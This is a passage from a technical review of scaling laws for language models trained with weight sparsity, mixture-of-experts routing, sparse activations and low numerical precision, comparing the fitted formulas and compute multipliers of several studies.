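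For a given amount of text, loss is lowest at 45 to 50 percent sparsity. Wu and colleagues also looked for the sparse run that needs the least compute to match the best loss a dense model can reach on the same text. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, that run is about 60 percent sparse, has 0.68 billion non-zero weights instead of 2.60 billion, and uses about an eighth of the training compute. The saving is so large partly because extra compute barely improves a dense model near the best loss that a limited text can support, so even a slight advantage in loss saves a lot of compute. If the compute figure counts only operations on non-zero weights, as the paper's basic compute formula does, the saving would fall to about a factor of three on hardware that cannot skip zeros. For 13 and 130 billion unique tokens, the sparsity that needs the least compute rises to about 70 percent, but these results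 extrapolate well beyond the 2.6 billion tokens the paper tested.

### What small sweeps cannot show

All three laws were fitted to small models. The largest had 85 million non-zero weights for T5, 468 million for the average-parameter law and 960 million for repeated data. The T5 runs were also heavily overtrained, with roughly 190 or more tokens per non-zero weight. The frontier ratio of 1.16 therefore depends on extrapolating the law to lower token counts than the sweep covered.

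The T5 sweep could also be too narrow to reveal a small change in the exponent, since N varies by only a factor of 64. If sparsity lowered b_N from 0.245 to 0.235, the gain would shrink by 16 percent across the sweep. That would change the loss by only about 0.03, and adjustments to the other fitted constants could offset part of the change. Over the next thousandfold increase in size, the gain at 50 percent sparsity would fall from a ratio of 1.16 to 0.87.

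A persistent error could go unnoticed even more easily, because none of the three laws has a term for one. If the product is 1.16, a persistent error ε of 0.004 would cancel the whole advantage at Gopher's compute budget, under the corrected Chinchilla constants. The average prediction error in Jin and colleagues' fit is four times as large.

Settings tuned on small models can be wrong for larger ones. In the 2023 study, Frantar and colleagues also tried AC/DC, a method that alternates between sparse and dense phases. With 1.3 million non-zero weights, raising the sparsity from 50 to 87.5 percent lowered its perplexity from 17.11 to 14.59, slightly better than gradual pruning. With 42 million, its perplexity was 6.11 at both sparsities, while gradual pruning still improved to 5.81. Researchers using only AC/DC would have concluded that the benefit of high sparsity disappears as models grow.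 The team instead suspected that AC/DC's settings needed retuning for larger models, and chose gradual pruning because it worked at every size without retuning.

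## Training sweeps over mixture-of-experts sparsity

Researchers have run much larger sweeps over mixture-of-experts models than over models with zeroed weights, with models of up to 79 billion parameters in one case. Some of the scaling laws fitted to these sweeps also let sparsity change the exponents, unlike the laws for zeroed weights.

### Total and active parameters

Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with E feed-forward blocks called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores every expert. The K highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. Different tokens may go to different experts.

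The model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters, N_tot, are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters, N_act, are the weights that a single token passes through. Training takes about 6·N_act·D operations. One model trained for *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) has 32 experts per layer and uses one per token, which gives it 5.0 billion total parameters and 321 million active ones. Its sparsity is 97 percent by inactive experts but 94 percent by inactive parameters, because every token uses the attention weights. Papers use both definitions. Neither refers to weights equal to zero, since other tokens use the weights that one token skips.

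A mixture-of-experts model needs about as much computation per token as a dense model of size N_act, but as much memory as one of size N_tot, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Setting a weight to zero removes it for every token, which can save both memory and computation, provided that the storage format omits the zeros and the hardware skips them. Mixture-of-experts models don't need such hardware because each expert is an ordinary dense block.

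### An early law with a changing exponent

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind with three routing methods, up to 512 experts and up to 200 billion total parameters. They fitted

log L = a·log N_act + b·log Ê + c·log N_act·log Ê + d,

where Ê is an adjusted expert count that levels off when E is very large. The product term lets the exponent on N_act depend on the number of experts. For the best routing method, the fitted exponent falls from 0.080 in a dense model to 0.064 with 128 experts, so experts help large models less. By these coefficients, 128 experts make a 5-million-parameter model perform like a dense one about ten times its size, but a 1.3-billion-parameter model like one only 3.6 times its size. The benefit would vanish at 937 billion active parameters.

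A constant multiplier on active parameters could have produced this apparent change in exponent. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens, and the formula has no term for the loss floor, which is the loss that remains when N_act is very large. If experts made each active parameter count as five, the slope of log L against log N at 100 million parameters would fall from 0.099 to 0.064 under the corrected Chinchilla constants with 130 billion tokens. That drop is larger than the one Clark and colleagues measured, and it arises only because the better model is closer to its floor.

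Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also blame the fixed token count. They found that the best expert model at a given budget has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. Comparing the two kinds of model at equal tokens therefore leaves the expert models undertrained.

### A law in which tokens vary too

Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the number of tokens as well. They trained over 280 models with 1 to 32 experts and up to 2.7 billion active parameters, and fitted

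L = a·Ê^δ·N_act^(α + γ·ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ·ln Ê) + c,

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)^(−1)) + 1/E_max.

The fitted values are a = 35.91, α = −0.1889, δ = −0.2285, γ = 0.0098, b = 35.98, β = −0.1775, ω = 0.5529, ζ = −0.0259, c = 1.3637, E_start = 2.0732 and E_max = 290.45. For any fixed number of experts, the formula is a Chinchilla law with α and β written as negative numbers. The largest error on 30 held-out runs with the lowest losses was 0.018.

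The table gives the size and data exponents for three expert counts. The last three columns follow from the published coefficients. The compute multiplier is the factor by which a dense model's compute budget would need to grow to match the expert model's loss, when each has its best size and token count.

| Experts | Size exponent | Data exponent | Frontier exponent κ | Multiplier at 10^20 operations | Multiplier at 10^22 operations |
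|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.098 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.098 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Adding experts lowers the exponent on model size and raises the exponent on data. The advantage over dense models therefore shrinks as models grow at a fixed number of tokens, as Clark and colleagues found, but increases with more tokens at a fixed model size. The two changes nearly cancel along the compute-optimal frontier, where the slope is about 4 percent steeper than for dense models.

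A constant multiplier on N_act does not fit this law, because it would raise the best ratio of tokens to active parameters by the same factor at every budget. In the published optima for 32 experts, the factor falls from 6.5 at 10^20 operations to 2.4 at 10^22.

The change in the frontier's slope is less certain. It alters the loss by only about 0.012 over a hundredfold range of compute, and the largest training run used about 5 × 10^20 operations. The separate size and data terms also become implausible when extrapolated. Above about 14 billion active parameters, the size term is larger with 32 experts than with none, as if the extra weights made the model worse, and the data term accounts for all of the predicted advantage.

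### Whether the advantage grows with compute

Tian and colleagues, who train these models at scale in Ant Group's Ling team, measured the compute multiplier directly and call it efficiency leverage. They trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, and fitted

EL = Â^(a + d·log C + γ·(log G)² + β·log G),

where Â is an adjusted share of active experts and G is the granularity, which is higher when a layer is divided into more and smaller experts. The fit gives a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its main prediction, a leverage of over 7 at 10^22 operations with 3.1 percent of experts active and a granularity of 12.

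Because d is negative and Â is below 1, the leverage grows with compute. With 3.1 percent of experts active, each tenfold increase in C raises the leverage by 26 percent under this law and by 9 percent under the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues. Between 10^22 and 10^25 operations, it doubles from 7 to about 14 under this law and rises from 3.4 to 4.5 under theirs.

The Ling team tested its prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used a seventh of the compute, but the final losses differed by only about 0.01, and it averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against the dense model's 44.0. This is good evidence for the size of the multiplier, but a test at one compute budget can't show that the multiplier grows with compute.

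Tian and colleagues fit their loss curves with power laws that have no irreducible loss term, as Clark and colleagues did. That omission can't explain Tian and colleagues' result, because it would make a constant multiplier appear to shrink with compute.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide some independent support in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They trained models at sparsities from 0 to 98 percent and budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations, and found no significant difference between budgets in how steeply loss fell with sparsity. If the multiplier were constant, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that the reduction in loss from sparsity should have nearly halved from the smallest budget to the largest. But the paper gives no margin of error for the comparison.

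Model shape could explain part of any change in slope. According to *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best ratio of expert compute to attention compute rises with the budget, and rises faster in less sparse models. A sweep that keeps the shape fixed, as most of Ludziejewski and colleagues' runs do, would drift from the best shape at a rate that depends on sparsity. The effect may be small, since Tian and colleagues found that loss barely changed as attention's share of compute varied from 20 to 50 percent.

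In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives a more conservative theoretical baseline, an upper bound on error with the same exponents as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters. Routing adds only a logarithmic term. Because this is a worst-case bound, error could fall faster with scale in practice.

### No agreement on a persistent term

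These laws assume that loss has the same floor with and without experts. Abnar and colleagues dropped this assumption and fitted

L = a·N_tot^(−α) + b·D^(−β) + c·(1 − S)^(−λ) + d·(1 − S)^(−δ)·N_tot^(−γ) + e.

The term c·(1 − S)^(−λ) depends only on sparsity, so scaling does not remove it. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fits the same form with an added factor for granularity. Its sweep, run at Amazon, reached 79 billion total parameters, with 104 million to 2.7 billion active.

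The two fits disagree even on the sign of the effect. In Abnar and colleagues' fit, raising sparsity from 50 to 95 percent lowers the floor by 0.13, based on the coefficients reproduced in *Generalizing Scaling Laws for Dense and Sparse Large Language Models* (Hossain, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In Sarkar and colleagues' fit, the same change raises the floor by 0.07. Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data do not determine λ on its own, because other coefficients can change to compensate for it. Both laws fit held-out runs well, so a good fit is not evidence that a persistent term is real. More elaborate formulas don't remove this problem. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five factors, including the share of experts that process every token, and reports a better fit than earlier laws refitted to the same runs.

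### How sparse an expert model should be

In all the recent sweeps, sparser models did better when compute was the only limit. Tian and colleagues got the lowest loss at every compute budget with 0.8 percent of experts active, the smallest share they tried. Abnar and colleagues found that as sparsity rises, the best model has more total parameters, fewer active ones and more training tokens.

When total parameters are capped, however, each increase in sparsity removes active parameters, and beyond some point this hurts model quality more than the additional tokens help. In Abnar and colleagues' sweep, the best sparsity rises with the permitted total size and falls as the compute budget grows. (The paper's closing summary states the opposite for the budget, but its main analysis and appendix both report a fall.) For most budgets, models of up to about 500 million parameters did best with no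 sparsity.

Ludziejewski and colleagues' law gives the same pattern for a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The best number of experts falls from at least 32 at 10^21 operations to 16 at 10^22, 8 at 10^23 and 1 at 10^24. Experts can still lower loss under a memory cap when the compute budget is modest. At 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute, models with two or four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model because they could train on more tokens.

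For zeroed weights the best sparsity rises with compute instead, but there the cap is on non-zero weights and not on total size.

Hardware efficiency also limits how sparse a model should be. For a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 operations, Sarkar and colleagues' law puts the best sparsity at 98.5 percent, the top of its range. But on four nodes of NVIDIA B200 chips running for five days, models more than 96 percent sparse could not complete that many operations, because they used the chips less efficiently. When the calculation accounted for each model's achievable speed, the best sparsity fell inside the range, and the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at 98.5 percent.

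Training loss may also overstate the value of high sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that among models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, but not on most other tasks.

### What carries over to zeroed weights

The multipliers for mixture-of-experts models do not carry over to weight sparsity. The Ling team's model performs like a dense model with seven times its active parameters, but it stores 17.5 billion weights to match a dense model with 6.1 billion, or about 0.35 dense parameters per stored weight. The half-sparse T5 models matched 1.59 dense parameters per non-zero weight. Mixture-of-experts models achieve a larger gain per operation by using far more memory, which zeroing weights is often meant to save.

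The changes in exponent may not carry over to weight sparsity either. The data exponent could rise with more experts because a model with more stored weights can make use of more text, whereas zeroing weights leaves fewer stored. Still, the mixture-of-experts results are a reason for caution about the weight-sparsity laws, which gave every sparsity level the same exponents. Adding experts changes the size and data exponents in opposite directions, and a formula with shared exponents could not have shown this.

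Hossain and colleagues propose a single scaling law for mixture-of-experts sparsity and weight sparsity, based on the number of active or non-zero parameters. They compare it with the predictions of earlier laws, at the settings used in those earlier studies, rather than with new training runs. The law's exponents also do not depend on sparsity. For both reasons, it can't establish that the two kinds of sparsity scale alike.

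### Sparse activations

A third kind of sparsity leaves all the weights in place and zeroes part of each layer's input. *Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the inputs with the largest absolute values in every matrix multiplication, so the processor can skip the weights that would multiply the others. The choice of inputs changes with every token, as the choice of experts does, but it applies to individual numbers instead of whole blocks.

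Wang and colleagues fitted the loss of models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters to L = E + A(S)·N^(−α), with A(S) = B + C·e^(β/(1 − S)) and α = 0.10, where N is the total parameter count and S is the share of inputs set to zero. At a fixed amount of computation per generated token, loss is lowest at 45.58 percent sparsity. Calculated from the rounded coefficients, the gain at that point is equivalent to about 20 percent more active parameters, far less than the gain from mixture-of-experts. For models whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, the best sparsity is 61.25 percent.

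With a constant exponent, this form of sparsity acts only as a multiplier on N. Wang and colleagues argued for the constant exponent from how loss should behave as sparsity changes, but did not test it against a fit with a varying exponent. Their law also holds the number of training tokens fixed, so it can't show whether sparsity affects the data term.

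## Training sweeps over numerical precision

As with sparsity, the main question about lower precision is how the damage changes with scale. Five sweeps published between November 2024 and February 2026 reached different answers. The earliest treated bits purely as a multiplier on model size. Two later ones found that the damage grows with training data, and another fitted an error term that remains at any scale.

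### Bits as effective parameters

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They separately varied the precision of the weights, the activations and the key-value cache (the attention blocks' record of earlier tokens) from 3 to 12 bits. They used integer formats and rounded values only in the forward pass.

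Their law is the Chinchilla law with N replaced by ρ_N·N, where

ρ_N = (1 − e^(n_w − P_w/γ_w))·(1 − e^(n_a − P_a/γ_a))·(1 − e^(n_kv − P_kv/γ_kv)).

P is the number of bits in each part of the model, γ sets how quickly extra bits stop mattering, and n is an offset. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted constants.

| Part | γ | n | Factor at 4 bits | Factor at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
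| Weights | 2.67 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Activations | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Key-value cache | 0.96 | 2.42 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Activations tolerate low precision least. Their factor reaches zero at 3.1 bits and, consistent with this, runs with 3-bit activations often diverged. To test whether the three factors multiply, the team fitted each factor to runs that rounded only the corresponding part of the model, then used these fits to predict the runs that rounded several parts. The predictions were about as good as those from a joint fit.

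The team compared six forms of the law on runs that rounded only the weights. It scored them by R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains, on runs left out of the fit. A multiplier on N scored 0.82 and a multiplier on D scored 0.74. Separate multipliers on both scored 0.84, but this form needs an extra constant, so the team kept the multiplier on N alone. An error that depends only on the number of bits, and so persists at any scale, scored lowest, at 0.71. This is weak evidence against a persistent error, because the form also assumed that the error follows a power law in the number of bits, and the team found power laws too gradual to match the data. The team did not test a persistent error alongside a multiplier, and none of the six forms lets the damage grow with training data.

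### The 7-to-8-bit optimum

Under a law of this kind, as the first section showed, the best precision maximizes s·ρ_N and is the same at every budget. Kumar and colleagues give all three parts the same number of bits P, so with s = 16/P the quantity to maximize is ρ_N/P. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero, with the offsets included, gives

Σ 1/(γ·(e^(P/γ − n) − 1)) = 1/P,

where the sum runs over the three parts. The left side is the proportional gain in effective parameters per additional bit, and the right side is the proportional increase in cost. (The paper prints this condition in two versions, one with a stray factor α and the other with a stray ρ_N^(−α), but compute does not enter either of them.)

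The table shows the ratio, calculated with the published constants. The last column is the product s·ρ_N relative to 16 bits, which is how much more compute a 16-bit run would need to reach the same loss.

| Bits | ρ_N | ρ_N/P | Compute multiplier over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.085 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.102 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.106 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.103 | 1.67 |
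| 12 | 0.97 | 0.081 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.062 | 1.00 |

By this calculation, the optimum is 7.0 bits, and anything from 6 to 8 bits comes within 4 percent of it. Four-bit training is worse than 16-bit training. Without the offsets, the optimum would be about 3.5 bits for the same values of γ.

The team tested the prediction by training models of 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters in 4- to 32-bit formats, all with the same nominal training compute. Loss was lowest near 7 to 8 bits, as predicted. These runs used floating-point formats, and their losses were somewhat lower than the fit to integer-format runs predicted, most noticeably at 4 bits.

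Kumar and colleagues also advise developers who train in low precision to use more parameters and less data. The advice to use less data comes from an algebra error that drops a factor of 1/P from the optimal number of tokens. With the factor restored, the best 8-bit run has about 1.55 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens of the best 16-bit run. The optimal number of tokens falls below its 16-bit value only when precision is below about 4.3 bits.

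If model size is fixed, the best precision instead grows with the logarithm of compute, because the benefit of more tokens shrinks as a power of compute while the damage from rounding shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. With the fitted constants, the best precision is 8 bits at about 30 tokens per parameter, 10 bits at 150, 12 bits at 630 and 14 bits at 2,600. The 14-bit figure is an extrapolation, since the sweep stopped at about 870 tokens per parameter.

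### Floating-point formats

Production training uses floating-point numbers, in which exponent bits and mantissa bits do different jobs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, varied the two separately in 366 runs at Tencent, with 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. They found that a law based on total bits fitted poorly for the smallest format, which has one exponent bit, one mantissa bit and a sign. Their own law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla loss:

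(D^β/N^α)·log₂(b)/(k·(e + 0.5)^3.19·(m + 0.5)^2.95).

Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, b is the number of values that share a scale, and k is about 11,300. The exponents α = 0.237 and β = 0.516 are the same as in the Chinchilla terms. The team first fitted the penalty's exponents on N and D freely, found them close to α and β, and then made them match. The law also predicted the losses of test models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters well.

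Exponent bits have a larger power than mantissa bits in the fitted scaling law, which indicates that they help slightly more. The best split between the two is E2M1 at 4 bits, E4M3 at 8 bits and E8M7 at 16 bits, all of which hardware makers already use.

Because the penalty grows with D while the ordinary data term shrinks, training beyond a critical data size makes the model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, that size is 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. The FP4 limit, 400 tokens per parameter, is within the range of current practice for small models. Under Kumar and colleagues' training law, by contrast, more data always lowers the loss.

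Under this law, each format adds a constant penalty to the loss-compute frontier, because D^β/N^α has the same value at every budget when model size and data are in their best proportion. With blocks of 128, the penalty is about 0.02 for FP4 and 0.0003 for FP8. A developer could reduce the FP4 penalty somewhat by training a larger model on less data. In the limit of very large budgets, this shift would remove the constant penalty but lower the frontier's exponent from 0.16 to 0.10.

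When the penalty for low precision stays constant, more bits become worthwhile as the rest of the loss shrinks. If compute is again proportional to the number of bits, the law predicts that the best precision is between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations. The fitted constants give 4.2 bits at 10^21, 5.3 at 10^25 and 7.6 at 10^31, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the best number of bits by only about 6 percent.

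These optima are probably too low for real training. Sun and colleagues rounded the weights in both passes, but rounded the activations only where the backward pass reuses them. They kept the forward activations and the incoming gradients in BF16, because rounding those to 3 bits hurt model quality much more. Every matrix multiplication therefore had one 16-bit input, and current processors need both inputs in the lower-precision format to run faster. The compute estimates for these runs therefore include savings that the hardware could not deliver.

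### Errors that grow with data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, measured the damage more directly. They trained each model in both BF16 and 4-bit integers, and modelled the difference in final loss. Their 268 quantized runs covered 74 to 595 million parameters, 10 to 100 billion tokens, and scales shared by anything from 32 numbers to a whole channel. The forward pass rounded the weights, the activations or both. With both rounded, the difference is

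δ = 0.158·D^0.0745·(log₂ G)^0.778/N^0.219,

where G is the number of values that share a scale. Going from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the error by 22 percent on average, and going from 74 to 594 million parameters lowered it by 34 percent. The formula also predicted the losses of models with 973 million parameters trained on 100 and 200 billion tokens.

The team compared this law with one in which compression only multiplies N, so that the error doesn't depend on data. For 4-bit weights alone, the multiplier law's predictions were off from the measured errors by 19.3 percent on average, and the new law's by 5.2 percent. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the figures were 8.5 and 4.7 percent. The multiplier law did worse even though it was fitted separately for each of the five group sizes. This is the most direct evidence that a constant ρ_N is wrong, but the discrepancy is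 small in absolute terms. For an error of 0.05, the difference between 8.5 and 4.7 percent is about 0.002 in loss, which could easily go undetected in a sweep that fits total loss.

The error from rounding weights grew by 43 percent as training data increased from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, while the error from rounding activations grew by only 12 percent. Activation error was larger than weight error in every setting and depended much more on group size. Much of the activation error came from the input to the second matrix of each feed-forward block, where a few values are far larger than the rest. Keeping that input at 8 bits reduced the total error by 20.5 percent with groups of 32 and by 42.9 percent with groups of 256.

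On the compute-optimal frontier, where N and D grow together, the 4-bit error shrinks more slowly than the model-size term of the Chinchilla law, so an equivalent ρ_N would fall with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter with groups of 32, the published coefficients imply a ρ_N of 0.84 for a model with 100 million parameters, 0.78 at 1 billion and 0.61 at 100 billion. The last value lies far outside the sweep, but such a trend would flatten the frontier, as a changed exponent does.

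### When to start rounding

Chen and colleagues rounded from the first step, but a developer can also train in 16 bits and switch to quantization-aware training later. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, varied the time of the switch in 757 runs at Apple. The models had 86 to 759 million parameters, the weights had 1, 2, 4 or 6 bits, and training ranged from 2.3 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier study had recommended spending 10 percent of training on the quantized phase. Dremov and colleagues found that the best share grows with training length, approximately as

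f = e^(−6.73/ln S), where S = D/(N·P/8)

is the number of tokens per byte of weights. For 4-bit weights this gives a share of 16 percent at 20 tokens per parameter and 44 percent at 2,000. For 1-bit weights, choosing the best share instead of 10 percent could halve the tokens needed for a given loss.

The recipe therefore affects how a sweep's results look. Keeping the quantized phase at 10 percent would make low precision look increasingly worse as training gets longer. But this cannot explain why the errors Chen and colleagues measured grow with data, because they rounded from the start, which comes closer to the best share in longer runs.

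Dremov and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' formula because the error it predicts grows without limit as data increases, which would eventually drive the loss to infinity. The objection is correct but matters little in practice. For a model with 595 million parameters and groups of 128, the formula's coefficients imply that more data starts to hurt only at about 280 trillion tokens.

In Dremov and colleagues' own law, the extra loss has three parts. One shrinks with model size and with the length of the quantized phase, and another shrinks with the length of both phases. The third is a persistent error:

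ε = 0.43·2^(−1.41·P).

The error is 0.16 at 1 bit, 0.06 at 2 bits, 0.009 at 4 bits and 0.001 at 6 bits. By the estimates in the first section, an error of 0.009 would matter for large training runs, since it would nearly cancel a 44 percent gain in effective compute at Gopher's budget.

The evidence for the 4-bit value is weak. The law's average error at 4 bits is 0.021, more than twice the size of ε. The team also fitted each precision separately, which described the losses slightly better overall. If the persistent error were real, the constant term in those fits should fall steadily as bits are added. It falls from 1.931 at 1 bit to 1.885 at 2 bits, but then rises to 1.923 at 4 bits before falling to 1.829 at 6 bits. There may well be a persistent error for 1-bit weights, but these fits do not establish one at 4 bits.

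The law also predicts how many tokens a model with 4-bit weights can be trained on while its perplexity stays within 0.5 percent of a 16-bit model's. The maximum is 84 billion tokens for a model with 500 million parameters and 2.8 trillion for one with 16 billion, or about 170 tokens per parameter in both cases. Like Chen and colleagues, the Apple team finds that the gap to 16 bits widens with more data, but in its law the gap has an upper limit.

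### One-bit weights under a memory limit

The main use of quantization-aware training is to fit a better model into a given amount of memory. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide that memory between more parameters and more bits per parameter. They trained models of 0.8, 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, rounding only the weights. Each block of 64 weights shared a scale, which added a quarter of a bit per weight. They compared an evenly spaced integer grid with a format that used k-means clustering to place the grid values where each tensor's weights were concentrated. The k-means format gave a lower loss at every precision.

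The team fitted a multiplier ρ_N = 1 − e^(−P/γ), with γ = 3.32 for the k-means format and 3.71 for integers. With memory N·P fixed, the best precision maximizes ρ_N/P, which in this fit means using the fewest bits possible. The formula guarantees this result for any value of γ, because ρ_N starts at zero and rises ever more slowly, so ρ_N/P falls with every additional bit. Kumar and colleagues' weight factor includes an offset, and with their constants the same calculation gives an optimum at about 2.7 bits. That value is an extrapolation, because they trained no weights below 3 bits. At 4 bits the two studies agree closely, with a ρ_N of about 0.7 for weights alone.

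The better evidence for very few bits comes from three finished models, each with about 7.8 gigabytes of weights: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits, and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. In that order, they scored 33.2, 50.9 and 51.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 27.9, 48.5 and 45.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Both low-precision models beat the 16-bit model on all twelve benchmarks, and the 1-bit model scored highest on nine. The fitted law predicts a narrow lead for the 1-bit model, with about 9.7 billion effective parameters, compared with 8.7 billion for the 4-bit model and 4.0 billion for the 16-bit model.

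This comparison is not evidence about the loss-compute frontier, because the models had unequal training budgets. Training the 31-billion-parameter model takes nearly eight times as much compute as training the 4-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. The larger model also runs more slowly, at 61 tokens per second, compared with 79 for the 4-bit model and 89 for the 16-bit model.

Training compute explains the difference between this result and Dremov and colleagues' finding that, for a fixed memory budget, the best number of bits falls as training compute grows. If rounding does not reduce the compute needed for training, a larger model with fewer bits per weight has to train on fewer tokens. The loss of data outweighs the gain in parameters when the compute budget is small, but hardly matters when it is large. Maskey and colleagues gave every model the same data, which corresponds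 to the case where training compute is no constraint. Kumar and colleagues assume that using fewer bits also reduces training compute, which removes the trade-off.

### Where the laws conflict

The table compares the five laws for a model whose number format does not change with scale.

| Study | What the runs rounded | Numbers sharing a scale | Extra loss with ten times the data | Extra loss along the compute-optimal frontier |
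|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights, activations and cache, forward pass | A channel (weights) or a whole tensor (activations) | Unchanged | Shrinks as fast as the model-size term |
| Sun and colleagues | Weights in both passes, activations in the backward pass | From 32 up to a whole tensor | 3.3 times as large | Roughly constant |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights and activations, forward pass | From 32 up to a channel or token | 1.2 times as large | Shrinks more slowly than the model-size term |
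| Dremov and colleagues | Weights, in the later part of training | A channel | Larger, up to a limit | Shrinks towards a floor |
| Maskey and colleagues | Weights, forward pass | 64 | Unchanged | Shrinks as fast as the model-size term |

The sharpest disagreement is over how fast the damage grows with data. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues covered the same range of tokens and similar model sizes, but over that range the penalty more than triples in Sun and colleagues' results and grows by about a fifth in Chen and colleagues'. Part of the difference may arise because only Sun and colleagues rounded numbers in the backward pass, which distorts the gradients and could do more harm as training goes on. The choice of formats may also matter. Many of Sun and colleagues' runs used 3-bit numbers, where the damage is largest, so those runs strongly influence the fitted exponents. The critical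 size of 0.4 trillion tokens for FP4 depends on those exponents, so it is less certain than the general finding that the damage grows with data.

The "unchanged" entries in the table are assumptions of the fitted formula. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Maskey and colleagues report testing a training law in which the damage grows with data. The direct comparison by Chen and colleagues makes some growth likely, at least for 4-bit weights.

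The best precision for training seems to depend mostly on how many numbers share a scale. Kumar and colleagues used one scale for a whole tensor of activations, so a single outlier could ruin the rounding of all the others. Chen and colleagues left this option out of their 4-bit sweep because it performed so badly. A rough calculation suggests that if activations were as easy to round as weights, with the same γ and n, the optimum in Kumar and colleagues' law would fall from 7.0 to about 5.7 bits. The compute multiplier for 4-bit training would rise from 0.77 to about 1.6, making 4 bits much better than 16 bits instead of worse. Kumar and colleagues' own tests support this, since giving each channel of activations its own scale made them almost as easy to round as weights with a single scale per tensor. The 4-bit optimum that Frantar, Evci and colleagues later found with a similar law therefore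 contradicts Kumar and colleagues' result less than it seems to.

None of the five sweeps rounded both inputs of all three multiplications in a training step, which is necessary for the full hardware speedup. Yet the two groups that derived a best precision for training, Kumar and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, assumed that the compute for the whole step falls in proportion to the number of bits. Two thirds of that compute is in the backward pass, which Kumar and colleagues left in high precision and Sun and colleagues rounded only in part. If rounding the rest of the backward pass reduces model quality further, both estimates of the best precision are too low.

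## Sparsity and precision measured on one scale

The sweeps over sparsity and over precision used different models, data and training recipes, so comparing multipliers across them can mislead. In 2025, Frantar and colleagues measured both kinds of compression in the same set-up. Later work looked for a property of the number format that would predict the multiplier without any training.

### One multiplier per kind of compression

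The team trained Llama-style models on web text, at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and fitted one constant ρ_N for each kind of compression. N counts every weight, including the zeros, whereas the 2023 sparsity law counted only the non-zero ones. The team compressed the models only in the forward pass and used the same learning rate and batch size as for uncompressed models. To check that this was fair, they tried several learning rates with 16-bit and 3-bit weights, and the learning rates ranked in the same order at both precisions.

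Rounding only the weights gave a ρ_N of 0.923 at 4 bits, 0.702 at 2 bits and 0.466 at 1 bit. This saves memory in the finished model but does not reduce training compute. Multiplying ρ_N by 16/P gives the size gain, which is how many times more memory a 16-bit model with the same loss would need. The size gain is 3.7 at 4 bits, 5.6 at 2 bits and 7.5 at 1 bit.

Other studies did not find 1 bit to be best. *ParetoQ* (Liu et al., 2025) found that 2-bit, 3-bit and ternary weights (limited to −1, 0 and 1) generally gave better accuracy for their size than 4-bit or 1-bit weights. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) used *QuEST*, a method for training at very low precision, and got the best results at 2 bits when they quantized only the weights.

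A constant ρ_N should not depend on the amount of training data. Frantar and colleagues repeated the sweep for two weight precisions with twice the data, and the original multipliers predicted the losses almost exactly. This is evidence against the penalty growing as fast as in Sun and colleagues' law, where it grows 43 percent with each doubling of the data. The check is too coarse to rule out the slower growth implied by Chen and colleagues' results, about 11 percent per doubling for 4-bit weights. An increase of that size would raise the loss of a 100-million-parameter model with 2-bit weights by only about 0.01 under the corrected Chinchilla constants.

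### Zeros and fewer bits at equal cost

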